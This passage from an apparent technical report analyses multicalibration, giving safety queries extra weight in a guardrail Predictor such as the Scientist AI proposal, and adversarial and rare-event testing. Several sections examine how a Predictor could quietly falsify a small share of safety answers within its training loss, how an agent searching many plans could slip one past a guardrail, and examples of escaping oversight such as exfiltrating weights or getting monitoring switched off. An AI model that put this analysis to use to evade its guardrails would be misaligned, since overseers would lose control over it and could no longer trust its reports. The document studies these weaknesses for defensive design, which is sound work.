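Calibration means that events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated overall while underestimating risk for one group and overestimating it for another. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires forecasts to be approximately calibrated within every group that a chosen class of tests can identify. Each test uses a case's recorded features to determine whether it belongs to a group. The class might contain a test for every combination of four attributes, such as "female, over 80, diabetic and a non-smoker". With 50 yes-or-no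 attributes, there are about 3.7 million such groups, and most overlap with many others.

Their algorithm repeatedly audits the forecasts and corrects them:

1. For each group and each forecast value, compare the forecast with the observed rate of events.
2. Find a combination where the gap is larger than allowed.
3. Move those forecasts to the observed rate.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

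Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of complications, and 200 of them have complications. Of the 1,000 patients, 400 are over 80 and 400 have diabetes, including 100 who are in both groups. Complications occur in 50 of the 100 in both groups, 90 of the 300 who are over 80 without diabetes, 30 of the 300 who have diabetes but are not over 80, and 30 of the 300 in neither group. The table shows the corrections the algorithm makes if it always chooses the one that lowers the mean squared error most.

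| Patients corrected | Number | Old forecast | New forecast | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 400 | 20% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Everyone still at 20% | 600 | 20% | 10% | 0.006 |
| Diabetic patients now at 35% | 100 | 35% | 50% | 0.00225 |
| Everyone still at 35% | 300 | 35% | 30% | 0.00075 |

Diabetic patients had a complication rate of exactly 20%, so their forecasts looked accurate at first. Two errors had cancelled out, and the correction for patients over 80 exposed them. Patients in both groups end up with the correct forecast, 50%, although no test checked that overlap separately. With an allowed gap of six percentage points, the loop would have stopped before the last correction.

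Each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of cases corrected times the square of the gap. Since that error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, the loop must end. If every correction covers at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least five percentage points, the loop ends after at most 40,000 corrections. On a finite sample, repeated audits can start to fit noise, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues blur the measured rates with a technique from data privacy.

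### Calibration on a group and low loss on it

Low excess loss on a group implies good calibration there, because forecasts close to the true probabilities must be roughly right on average. But good calibration does not guarantee low excess loss. Suppose half of a group has no risk and the other half has a 60% risk. A forecast of 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its mean excess log loss is 0.27 nats. A guardrail that acted only on forecasts of at least 40% would miss every dangerous case in the group.

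For squared loss, the excess splits exactly into two parts:

mean of (f − p)² = mean of (f − r)² + mean of (p − r)².

Here f is the forecast, p is the true probability, and r is the average true probability among the group's cases with the same forecast. Calibrating the group removes the first part, which is zero in this example. The second part is 0.09, and it remains unless some test in the class separates the safe half from the dangerous half. The extra requirement adds little to average squared error, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can nearly match any given predictor on that measure.

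A stronger goal is for one predictor to have nearly as low a loss on every group as the best model in the class for that group. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) shows that for some losses no predictor can do this. Log loss and squared loss don't have that problem, because the true probabilities are the best forecasts for every group at once. Even then, the error bound that *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) gives for each group depends on the group's size.

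### Small groups and the choice of tests

Definitions of multicalibration handle small groups in one of two ways. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cover only groups above a minimum share γ. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a definition that covers every group but allows larger errors on smaller ones. The mean squared gap between forecasts and observed rates on a group with share s can be as large as α/s, where α is a constant. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be 10 percentage points on a group with 10% of the data and 32 points on one with 1%, and there is no limit on a group with 0.1%. This bound has the same form as the dilution bound, so multicalibration doesn't solve the problem of rare groups.

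With a minimum share, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs at most on the order of

ln N / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

examples, where N is the number of groups and α is now the allowed gap. Only the logarithm of N appears, so 3.7 million groups contribute a factor of about 15. The minimum share is far more expensive. Lowering it from 10% to one in 100,000 multiplies the bound by a million. Better algorithms may need less, but any learner sampling from the whole population has to draw 100,000 cases, on average, to see one from such a group.

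*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that once the number of groups grows with the accuracy required, multicalibration with an average calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for calibration on the whole population alone. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples instead of four. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to other statistics, and the number of examples needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

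Computing time is a separate limit, since a simple audit has to check every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that auditing without this exhaustive search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts arbitrary labels slightly better than chance whenever some test in the class predicts them clearly better than chance. Computer scientists believe this task is intractable for many rich classes, so an audit may miss a group that the model predicts poorly.

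The guarantee also does not cover groups outside the chosen class, and the class cannot include every group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that almost any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on some group, such as the cases it gets wrong. CVaR has trouble with this group, which multicalibration avoids by allowing only tests that use information available before the outcome.

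### When multicalibration improves on ordinary training

Each correction in the audit lowers the squared error, so a model already trained close to the lowest achievable error has few large corrections left. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this link between low error and multicalibration. Hansen and colleagues tested the link with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that ignores groups and fits a single rising curve from a model's raw scores to probabilities. The table shows some of their worst-group calibration errors in percentage points, using the better of two multicalibration algorithms.

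| Model and data | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical spending survey | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Naive Bayes, medical spending survey | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

The one-point gain for the small neural network is within noise, and the team found no significant benefit for such networks on tabular data in general. Naive Bayes, a simple method known for overconfident forecasts, improved a lot, but isotonic regression improved it almost as much. On images and text, one of the multicalibration algorithms lowered worst-group error in five of six cases, although isotonic regression beat it on the toxic comments.

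The algorithms also need data that the model has not trained on. On a set of mortgage applications, holding back 40% of the training data gave the best worst-group calibration, but accuracy was best with 10% held back, about two points higher than with 40%. Another practical difficulty, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), is that the algorithms have to round forecasts to a limited set of values at every step.

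A developer with a handful of large groups should probably try isotonic regression first. The experiments are less informative about the millions of groups the theory allows, because the team chose a few groups that practitioners would likely care about.

### Language models

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to a predictor of whether a language model's answers are correct. Earlier work had defined groups by the question's topic. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step. A second language model sorted the answers into these groups.

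Calibrating by topic alone had hidden some large errors. On computer-security questions where the topic-calibrated predictor gave a confidence of 70% to 80%, its confidence averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% otherwise. The percentages imply a sample of fewer than 100 answers, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but a gap of about 25 points between confidence and accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

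The next table gives the predictor's mean squared error on new answers by the model Qwen3-8B to four sets of questions.

| Questions | Uncorrected | One correction for all answers | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
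| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which fits what Hansen and colleagues found. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the error by a further 4.5% to 15.0%. Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups on three of the four sets, so the choice of tests mattered more than whether they matched the subjects a developer wanted to protect. Fedorova and colleagues also report lower error when using the method to detect unsafe answers.

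The method can work even if the written reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the reasoning correlates with the predictor's errors. But it needs labelled examples from the setting where the predictor will operate. Fedorova and colleagues warn that corrections fitted to trivia questions may fail on political ones, although corrections based on reasoning transferred fairly well between their four benchmarks.

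## Giving high-stakes queries more weight in an AI world model

A world model predicts how the world will change, including the effects of an action, so an AI system can use one as a guardrail. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe. A model can retain everything it needs to predict rewards and still lose a detail that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

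Current guardrails can be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict whether actions that AI agents had taken in software workflows and simulated household tasks would break safety rules. Most of the actions were safe, so overall accuracy mostly reflected performance on safe actions. Predictions also tended to get worse for later steps.

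One possible remedy is to guarantee safety queries a minimum share of the training objective. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues require this of the Scientist AI Predictor, although their safety theorem depends mainly on other assumptions.

### The target and the guardrail

The Predictor's target is a posterior, which gives every statement a probability. Bayes' rule determines the posterior from a fixed dataset and a prior, which is a starting probability for each possible explanation of the world. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Only one set of answers is then optimal, so an optimal Predictor can't choose answers for their effects. But when they proposed Scientist AI in 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a real network will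 only approximate that optimum.

The guardrail compares the Predictor's probability of a harmful event specified by the designers if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system withholds the answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more.

Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.5% if the system withholds an answer and 10% if it releases it. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 3.1, so a guardrail with α = 1 should withhold it. But if the Predictor puts the risk of release at 1%, the estimated rise is only 0.7, and the system releases the answer.

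Overstating the risk of withholding the answer can do the same damage. If the Predictor correctly puts the risk of release at 10% but puts the risk of withholding at 5%, the rise in log-odds appears to be 0.75 and the system again releases the answer. This error adds only 0.035 nats to the expected log loss, compared with about 0.144 for understating the risk of release. Safety queries therefore need to include both forecasts.

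Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of queries with overconfident errors tends to zero as training continues, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries the system receives. They count a forecast as overconfident at level ρ if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same extreme. At ρ = 8%, a forecast of 1% counts if the posterior is 10%. In Remark 4.15 they acknowledge that rare exceptions can remain, because the guarantee covers the distribution of queries as a whole. If safety queries are 0.01% of the total, an overconfidence rate of 0.01% could mean that the forecast for every safety query is wrong.

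### What a minimum share guarantees

Requirement 5.17 makes the objective an average of losses over a training distribution of queries, which can differ from the distribution of queries users send. Safety queries must make up at least a share τ_s of the training distribution. They include the guardrail's queries about harm and every query whose answer could change the probability of harm.

With τ_s as the group's share and a residual loss of ε, the dilution bound limits the mean excess loss on safety queries to

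ε/τ_s.

The safety theorem does not use this bound, but the bound shows what the requirement achieves by itself. The table is for an assumed residual loss of 0.001 nats, and a query counts as falsified if the Predictor reports a 10% risk as 1%.

| Safety queries' share of the objective | Limit on their mean excess loss (nats) | Loss added if 1% of them are falsified | Loss added if all of them are falsified |
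|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (their natural share) | 10 | 0.00000014 | 0.000014 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00014 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |

If safety queries keep their natural share, the Predictor could answer every one falsely and add only 0.000014 nats to its loss. Raising their share to 10% rules this out, because the added loss would be 14 times the whole residual of 0.001 nats. But answering 1% of them falsely would add only 0.00014 nats, and up to 7% of the answers could be false before the added loss exceeded the residual.

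Giving safety queries a larger share of the objective helps only a little more, because the share can rise at most another tenfold. Even if it were half, the falsified 1% could still go unnoticed in the residual. If the falsified queries formed their own group, its mean excess loss would be the full 0.144 nats, but a developer would have to know which queries to put in it.

Log loss is also insensitive to errors about small risks. Bengio and colleagues leave the loss for each query open, but under log loss, giving a 0.1% risk as 0.01% adds only 0.0014 nats to the expected loss, a hundredth of what giving 10% as 1% adds. The error in log-odds, which the guardrail acts on, is almost the same in both cases. With τ_s at 10% and a residual of 0.001 nats, the Predictor could understate every 0.1% risk tenfold and stay well within the bound. Yet a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe may be reason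 enough to block an action. A loss based on the gap in log-odds would penalize both errors about equally, but calculating it requires the posterior probability, while log loss requires only the outcome.

For extra weight to prevent selective deviation, five things have to be true:

1. Developers can list the safety queries, or at least sample them.
2. The posterior's answers to them are available as training targets.
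3. Training lowers the loss on them.
4. The errors are not concentrated on a small part of the safety queries.
5. Weighting queries by their stakes does not reward the Predictor for bringing about particular outcomes.

### Listing the queries

The guardrail's questions are easy to generate because they all have the same form. A developer can take any query and answer and ask how likely the harm is if the system releases that answer, without knowing which answers are dangerous.

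But a guardrail has to query the Predictor about every answer, and most answers are harmless. Suppose these queries make up 10% of the objective, and one in 10,000 of them concerns a real risk. Queries about real risks then make up only 0.001% of the objective, so the dilution problem returns. Sampling more often where the Predictor already detects a risk would miss the most important cases, where it fails to detect one.

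The alternative is to choose subjects by independent judgement. In Bengio and colleagues' example of a system escaping human oversight, the subjects could include copying the model's weights to an outside server and persuading operators to switch off monitoring. This works for steps that are recognizably dangerous, but a harmful plan can also include ordinary ones, such as renting a server.

The designers must also define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question. Under Requirement 5.17, the definition affects training because it determines which queries count as safety queries, although Bengio and colleagues say it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. Queries about a type of harm that the designers overlook get no extra weight.

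### Knowing the right answers

The posterior is well defined, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a model of the whole world, so training approximates it by fitting recorded data and removing inconsistencies between answers. A query about the effects of releasing an answer has no recorded outcome before the release, so the Predictor must infer those effects from causal mechanisms learned from past events. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share a mechanism with some past one. This requirement is plausible for a known toxin, but it helps less with a new way of evading oversight, where the Predictor would have to combine familiar mechanisms in an unfamiliar way.

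A shortage of examples may be less of a problem here than in the image tasks. Bengio and colleagues plan to use the system's world model to generate synthetic training data for the Predictor, the part that answers questions, so a developer could produce as many safety queries as available computing power allows. But the target answers would depend on the same world model, so if it is wrong about a hazard, extra weight would make the Predictor learn the wrong answer more thoroughly.

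The posterior itself can also be wrong. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, the posterior may assign it a probability of 1% when the true risk is 30%, and a Predictor that copies the posterior will have an excess loss of zero. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorem does not settle.

Where reliable answers exist, testing may take less work than weighting. If experts could correctly answer 300 randomly chosen safety queries, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the falsified 1%. They would need to look at individual errors, because so few would barely change the mean. To have the same chance of finding errors that affect one safety query in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 answers.

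### Lowering the loss on safety queries

With positive weights, the posterior is still the best answer to every query, and the weights affect only how the remaining error is distributed. This effect can fade in large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, but a Predictor that keeps training on newly generated queries doesn't fit its data that closely.

The greater uncertainty is whether the residual would stay at 0.001 nats once safety queries made up 10% of the objective. If the Predictor began with an excess loss of 0.144 nats on each safety query, the residual would start at 0.014 nats or more. Training might not reduce it much if the queries are hard or their targets unreliable. Nobody has measured this for a Scientist AI Predictor.

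### Errors on a small part of the group

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formal case of a world model that is wrong in only one place. They study agents that move between a finite number of states, where each action leads to a given next state with some probability, and ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about its internal model of those probabilities.

Suppose an agent falls short of the best possible performance on a set of goals. One theorem shows that any false world model in which the same behaviour would look nearly optimal must differ from reality by at least a certain amount on some transition. The proof uses a worst case in which the whole discrepancy lies on a single state-action pair and the model is exactly right everywhere else. One of the test environments is a maze with 625 states and five actions, which makes 3,125 pairs. An error of 0.5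 on one of them would raise the average error by only 0.00016, even if every route to the goal depended on that pair. The proof shows that the assumptions allow error this concentrated, but not that training tends to produce it.

Lu and colleagues also show how to check an agent's estimate of a single transition probability. They give the agent goals that depend on how often one action leads to a particular state, and infer the estimate from its choices. If the agent comes within 1% of the best possible success rate on goals with 100 repetitions, the inferred probability is within about 0.8 percentage points of the true one.

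In the maze, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that had passed this check, but it often got stuck in loops when they lay on transitions that had failed. Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training harder on transitions that many successful plans depend on, which is close to giving high-stakes queries more weight. Their check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference.

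Bengio and colleagues partly avoid the problem of isolated errors by limiting their argument to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users through gradual influence, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all.

But if the guardrail answered a million safety queries over the same period, 10,000 errors would be only 1% of the answers. At 0.144 nats each and with τ_s at 10%, the errors would add 0.00014 nats to the loss, so they could still go undetected within a residual of 0.001.

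Rare guardrail errors become more harmful when an agent searches for plans that the guardrail will approve. Wang and colleagues note that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of dangerous plans and an agent proposes 100 different ones, the chance that it approves at least one is 63%, assuming independent errors. A low mean loss on the developer's sample of safety queries gives little protection against such a search.

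Dividing the safety queries into smaller groups helps if the division matches the pattern of errors. With 100 equal groups, errors on 1% of the queries would stand out if they all fell in one group. If the errors were spread evenly, each group's mean excess loss would be 0.0014 nats, the same as before the division.

### Weighting by stakes without rewarding outcomes

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a classifier trained with twice as much weight on one class "does have a preference". This could seem to rule out weighting by stakes, since the Predictor is supposed to have no preferences about outcomes.

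Because the weight in that example depends on the answer, it shifts the best forecast away from the true probability. Requirement 5.17 avoids this shift by basing the weight on the question alone. A developer who wants extra caution about harm can lower the guardrail's threshold without distorting the forecasts.

In Remark 5.8, Bengio and colleagues distinguish training a Predictor to forecast consequences from selecting it for the consequences of deploying it. Training can penalize a wrong forecast of an explosion, but it must not favour one Predictor over another because deploying it would make explosions less likely, even though fewer explosions would be good. A developer who raised the weight on queries whose answers had led to real accidents would seem to break this rule, because the objective would then depend on the effects of deployment. The developer can instead include the accidents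 in a later training run as ordinary records in a larger dataset.

The requirement also has a formal condition that the training distribution must give two queries the same weight if relabelling the future turns one into the other while leaving the past and the prior unchanged. Suppose harm will occur only if a future coin toss lands heads. Swapping heads and tails turns the question about harm into a question about an equally likely but harmless event. Both questions must get the same weight, so a query cannot get more weight just because it is labelled "harmful".

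This condition could limit how large τ_s can be. If every safety query had nine harmless counterparts, all ten would need equal weight, and safety queries could make up at most 10% of the objective. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how many counterparts a real safety query would have. A valid relabelling has to preserve the logic of the entire world, so many harms may have few or no counterparts that can be put into words. The condition would then barely limit τ_s, but it would also do little to prevent a preference about those harms.

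### What the safety theorem depends on

The theorem by Bengio and colleagues, who do not propose group DRO, bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it does not cap the error on each safety query. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, over the whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior.

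The proof divides all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short because a limit that holds within each band also holds for any mixture of bands. It is harder to show that the share and the multiplier are small.

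Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because very few patterns of error would support a particular harmful plan. If each of the chatbot guardrail's 10,000 errors occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share of Predictors with all of them would be 10^−20,000. They say this number is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The real share could be far larger, because errors often have a common cause. For example, a general tendency to underrate slow psychological influence could produce all 10,000 errors.

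C_bad may be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured C_bad. R_shell is also hard to measure, since a network with random parameters will almost never have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

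Giving safety queries extra weight could support this argument. In Remark B.4, Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if harmful errors lie in flat directions of the loss, where answers can change a lot while the loss hardly changes. At their natural share, errors on safety queries have little effect on the loss. With bands 0.001 nats wide, a Predictor that falsified its answers to all safety queries would usually stay in the same band as an honest one. With τ_s at 10%, it would be 14 bands higher, where further training would tend to correct it. However, a Predictor that falsified only 1% of these answers would still usually stay in the same band as an honest one.

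The extra weight could also loosen a more detailed version of the bound, which includes a term for how well one could identify dangerous Predictors from the information available during training, such as gradients and remaining errors. Giving safety queries more weight makes errors on them easier to detect, so the term could grow even though training would use that information to correct the errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the term is a conservative, worst-case measure.

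Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly might not make the whole system safe. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 50 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the effects add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.5% to about 31%, even though every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the posterior's guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment, and they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

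Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Agents still broke safety rules later in a task after receiving sandbox-verified predictions about individual actions. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so the gains did not always depend on accurate predictions.

### A worst case over hypotheses

Giving safety queries more weight can bring the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior. But the posterior averages over competing explanations, so it can understate a risk if the correct explanation currently looks unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses the most pessimistic explanation that is still plausible.

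Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an action's chance of causing harm is 1%, 10% and 60% under them, respectively. The average weighted by the posteriors is 2.4%. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. The guardrail uses the highest of the plausible theories' harm probabilities. With a cut-off of 5%, the first two theories qualify and it uses 10%. With a cut-off of 0.5%, all three qualify and it uses 60%.

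Bengio and colleagues prove that if the cut-off is low enough, the guardrail's estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true probability of harm, at all times and for every action it might consider. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often a query occurs, so it avoids the dilution problem. For 95% confidence, the cut-off has to be below 5% of the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is one in a million, the cut-off must be below one in 20 million. A cut-off that low makes the guardrail cautious, because very unlikely theories can block an action.

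The proof also assumes exact posterior probabilities. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate how likely each theory is and how much harm it predicts. If the network understated the harm under every theory, taking the highest estimate would not help. Bengio and colleagues list this approximation error as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the estimates. Giving safety queries extra weight is meant to reduce such errors, so the two methods could work together.

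One test of the idea used a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The agent begins without knowing which actions give the highest rewards. With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were few but rewards were small. With a cut-off close to 100%, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate cut-offs did about as well as simply using the posterior average.

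The average hid a serious weakness here too. With a high cut-off, the guardrail's estimate was usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Overall, the estimate was still at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory guaranteed, because of the results for less dangerous actions.

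## Errors on inputs that training never samples

Importance weighting, group DRO and CVaR all change how much a sampled query counts in training. A query that training never samples has no loss to reweight, so none of these methods acts on it directly, whatever weight a developer gives to its subject. If an AI system makes its worst mistakes on a few very unusual queries, failing to sample those queries is a more basic problem than choosing the wrong weight.

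### What sampling can miss

Suppose a type of query has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing on each draw. A training run of 10 million examples has a 1% chance of including it. To give this type 10% of the objective, a developer would need a weight of about 110 million. In 99 runs out of 100, that weight would have no effect. In the remaining run, a single example would make up more than 90% of the objective, and the model would fit it at the expense of almost everything else.

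The same arithmetic limits testing. If a failure has probability r per draw, the chance that n independent draws are all clean is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so n clean draws show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten million clean draws show that the rate is below about one in 3.3 million. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean draws.

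*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car was worth releasing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets for language models usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day.

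Some queries have no chance of appearing in training, for example because they concern a situation that has not arisen yet, so drawing more samples does not help with them. CVaR and divergence balls multiply the probabilities of cases in the training distribution, which leaves the probability of these queries at zero. Multicalibration can only audit sampled cases, and a minimum share for safety queries covers only those that a developer can generate.

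The model may still answer unsampled queries well. The same parameters produce all its answers, so training on related queries usually improves its answers to unsampled ones too. For example, a model that has learned what makes one toxin dangerous may judge an unfamiliar toxin correctly. But this depends on how the model generalizes, which the loss on sampled queries does not measure.

### Adversarial training

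Instead of waiting for a failure to come up by chance, a developer can look for one. In adversarial training, an adversary proposes inputs on which the model is likely to fail, and the model trains on them. The adversary may be a person, a program or another model. This is a form of DRO, with the objective

min over θ of max over q of (mean loss on inputs drawn from q),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and q is any distribution of inputs that the adversary can produce. In group DRO, q is a mixture of named groups. Here the adversary acts as a learned sampler, which can put all of q on a single query, even one that ordinary training data would never contain.

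If the adversary always found the input with the highest loss, a low loss on its proposals would guarantee a low loss on every query, and dilution would no longer matter. Real adversaries find only some failures, so when one finds none, the model may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derive a version of adversarial training from DRO over a Wasserstein ball, the kind of uncertainty set that lets inputs move. For each training input x, the adversary looks for a point x′ that maximizes

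loss at x′ − γ × (cost of moving from x to x′).

A larger γ keeps the adversary closer to the data. Training against this adversary protects against small changes to familiar inputs, but the adversary's search starts from the training examples, so it would probably miss a dangerous query unlike any of them.

### Learning where to look

An adversary that learns from experience needs examples of failure, and a good model rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright and a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's training run.

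Earlier versions of an agent fail more often, so Uesato and colleagues used records from the agent's training to train a network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting position. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

The same predictor can help estimate how often failures happen. The developer samples risky positions more often and gives each result an importance weight of p/q, where p is the position's natural probability and q is its probability under the new sampling. Suppose a type of failure has a natural rate of one in a billion, but the new sampling produces it 10% of the time. Each failure has a weight of 10^−8. If 100 of 1,000 draws fail, the estimate is 100 × 10^−8 / 1,000, which equals the natural rate of one in a billion.

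The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The figures for a first failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

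These large savings depend on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. That assumption is reasonable for a humanoid that gradually learns to balance, but much less certain for selective deviation, because a pattern of error that appeared late in training would be absent from earlier versions of the model.

Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting positions that had caused falls during training. One of the five humanoid agents never fell in these reruns, although it still fell from other positions. It had learned to handle the cases it had trained on without becoming reliable in general. A developer who trains on the failures an adversary finds risks the same result.

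### A test with human adversaries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on a language task. Their system had to continue a three-sentence story without any character being injured. One model wrote continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. The researchers treated any injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

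The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted as safe. A language model paraphrased these to produce more examples, and contractors found others with a tool that suggested wording changes. After each of these three rounds, the team added the new adversarial examples to the training data, removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, and trained a new classifier.

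Failures became harder to find after adversarial training. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final one. But most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the training had left some of the original weaknesses in place.

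Random testing did not show this improvement. On 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, and an intermediate classifier missed three. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a test of this size could not have detected a twofold improvement.

The time to find a failure is a more sensitive measure, but it depends on who is looking. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as injuries that the text only implied. The researchers used different tactics and found more blatant failures. If contractors take twice as long to find a failure, the model is therefore more resistant to them, but it may not be more resistant to a more determined or inventive adversary.

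The method also needs someone who can recognize a failure. Most people can tell whether a story describes an injury, but a forecast of the effects of releasing an answer is much harder to check.

### Estimating a probability without finding an example

It is sometimes possible to estimate how often a model gives an output without finding any input that produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular one is about 1 in 2^256.

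Wu and Hilton tested whether anything similar works for small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose output tokens that the models produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens.

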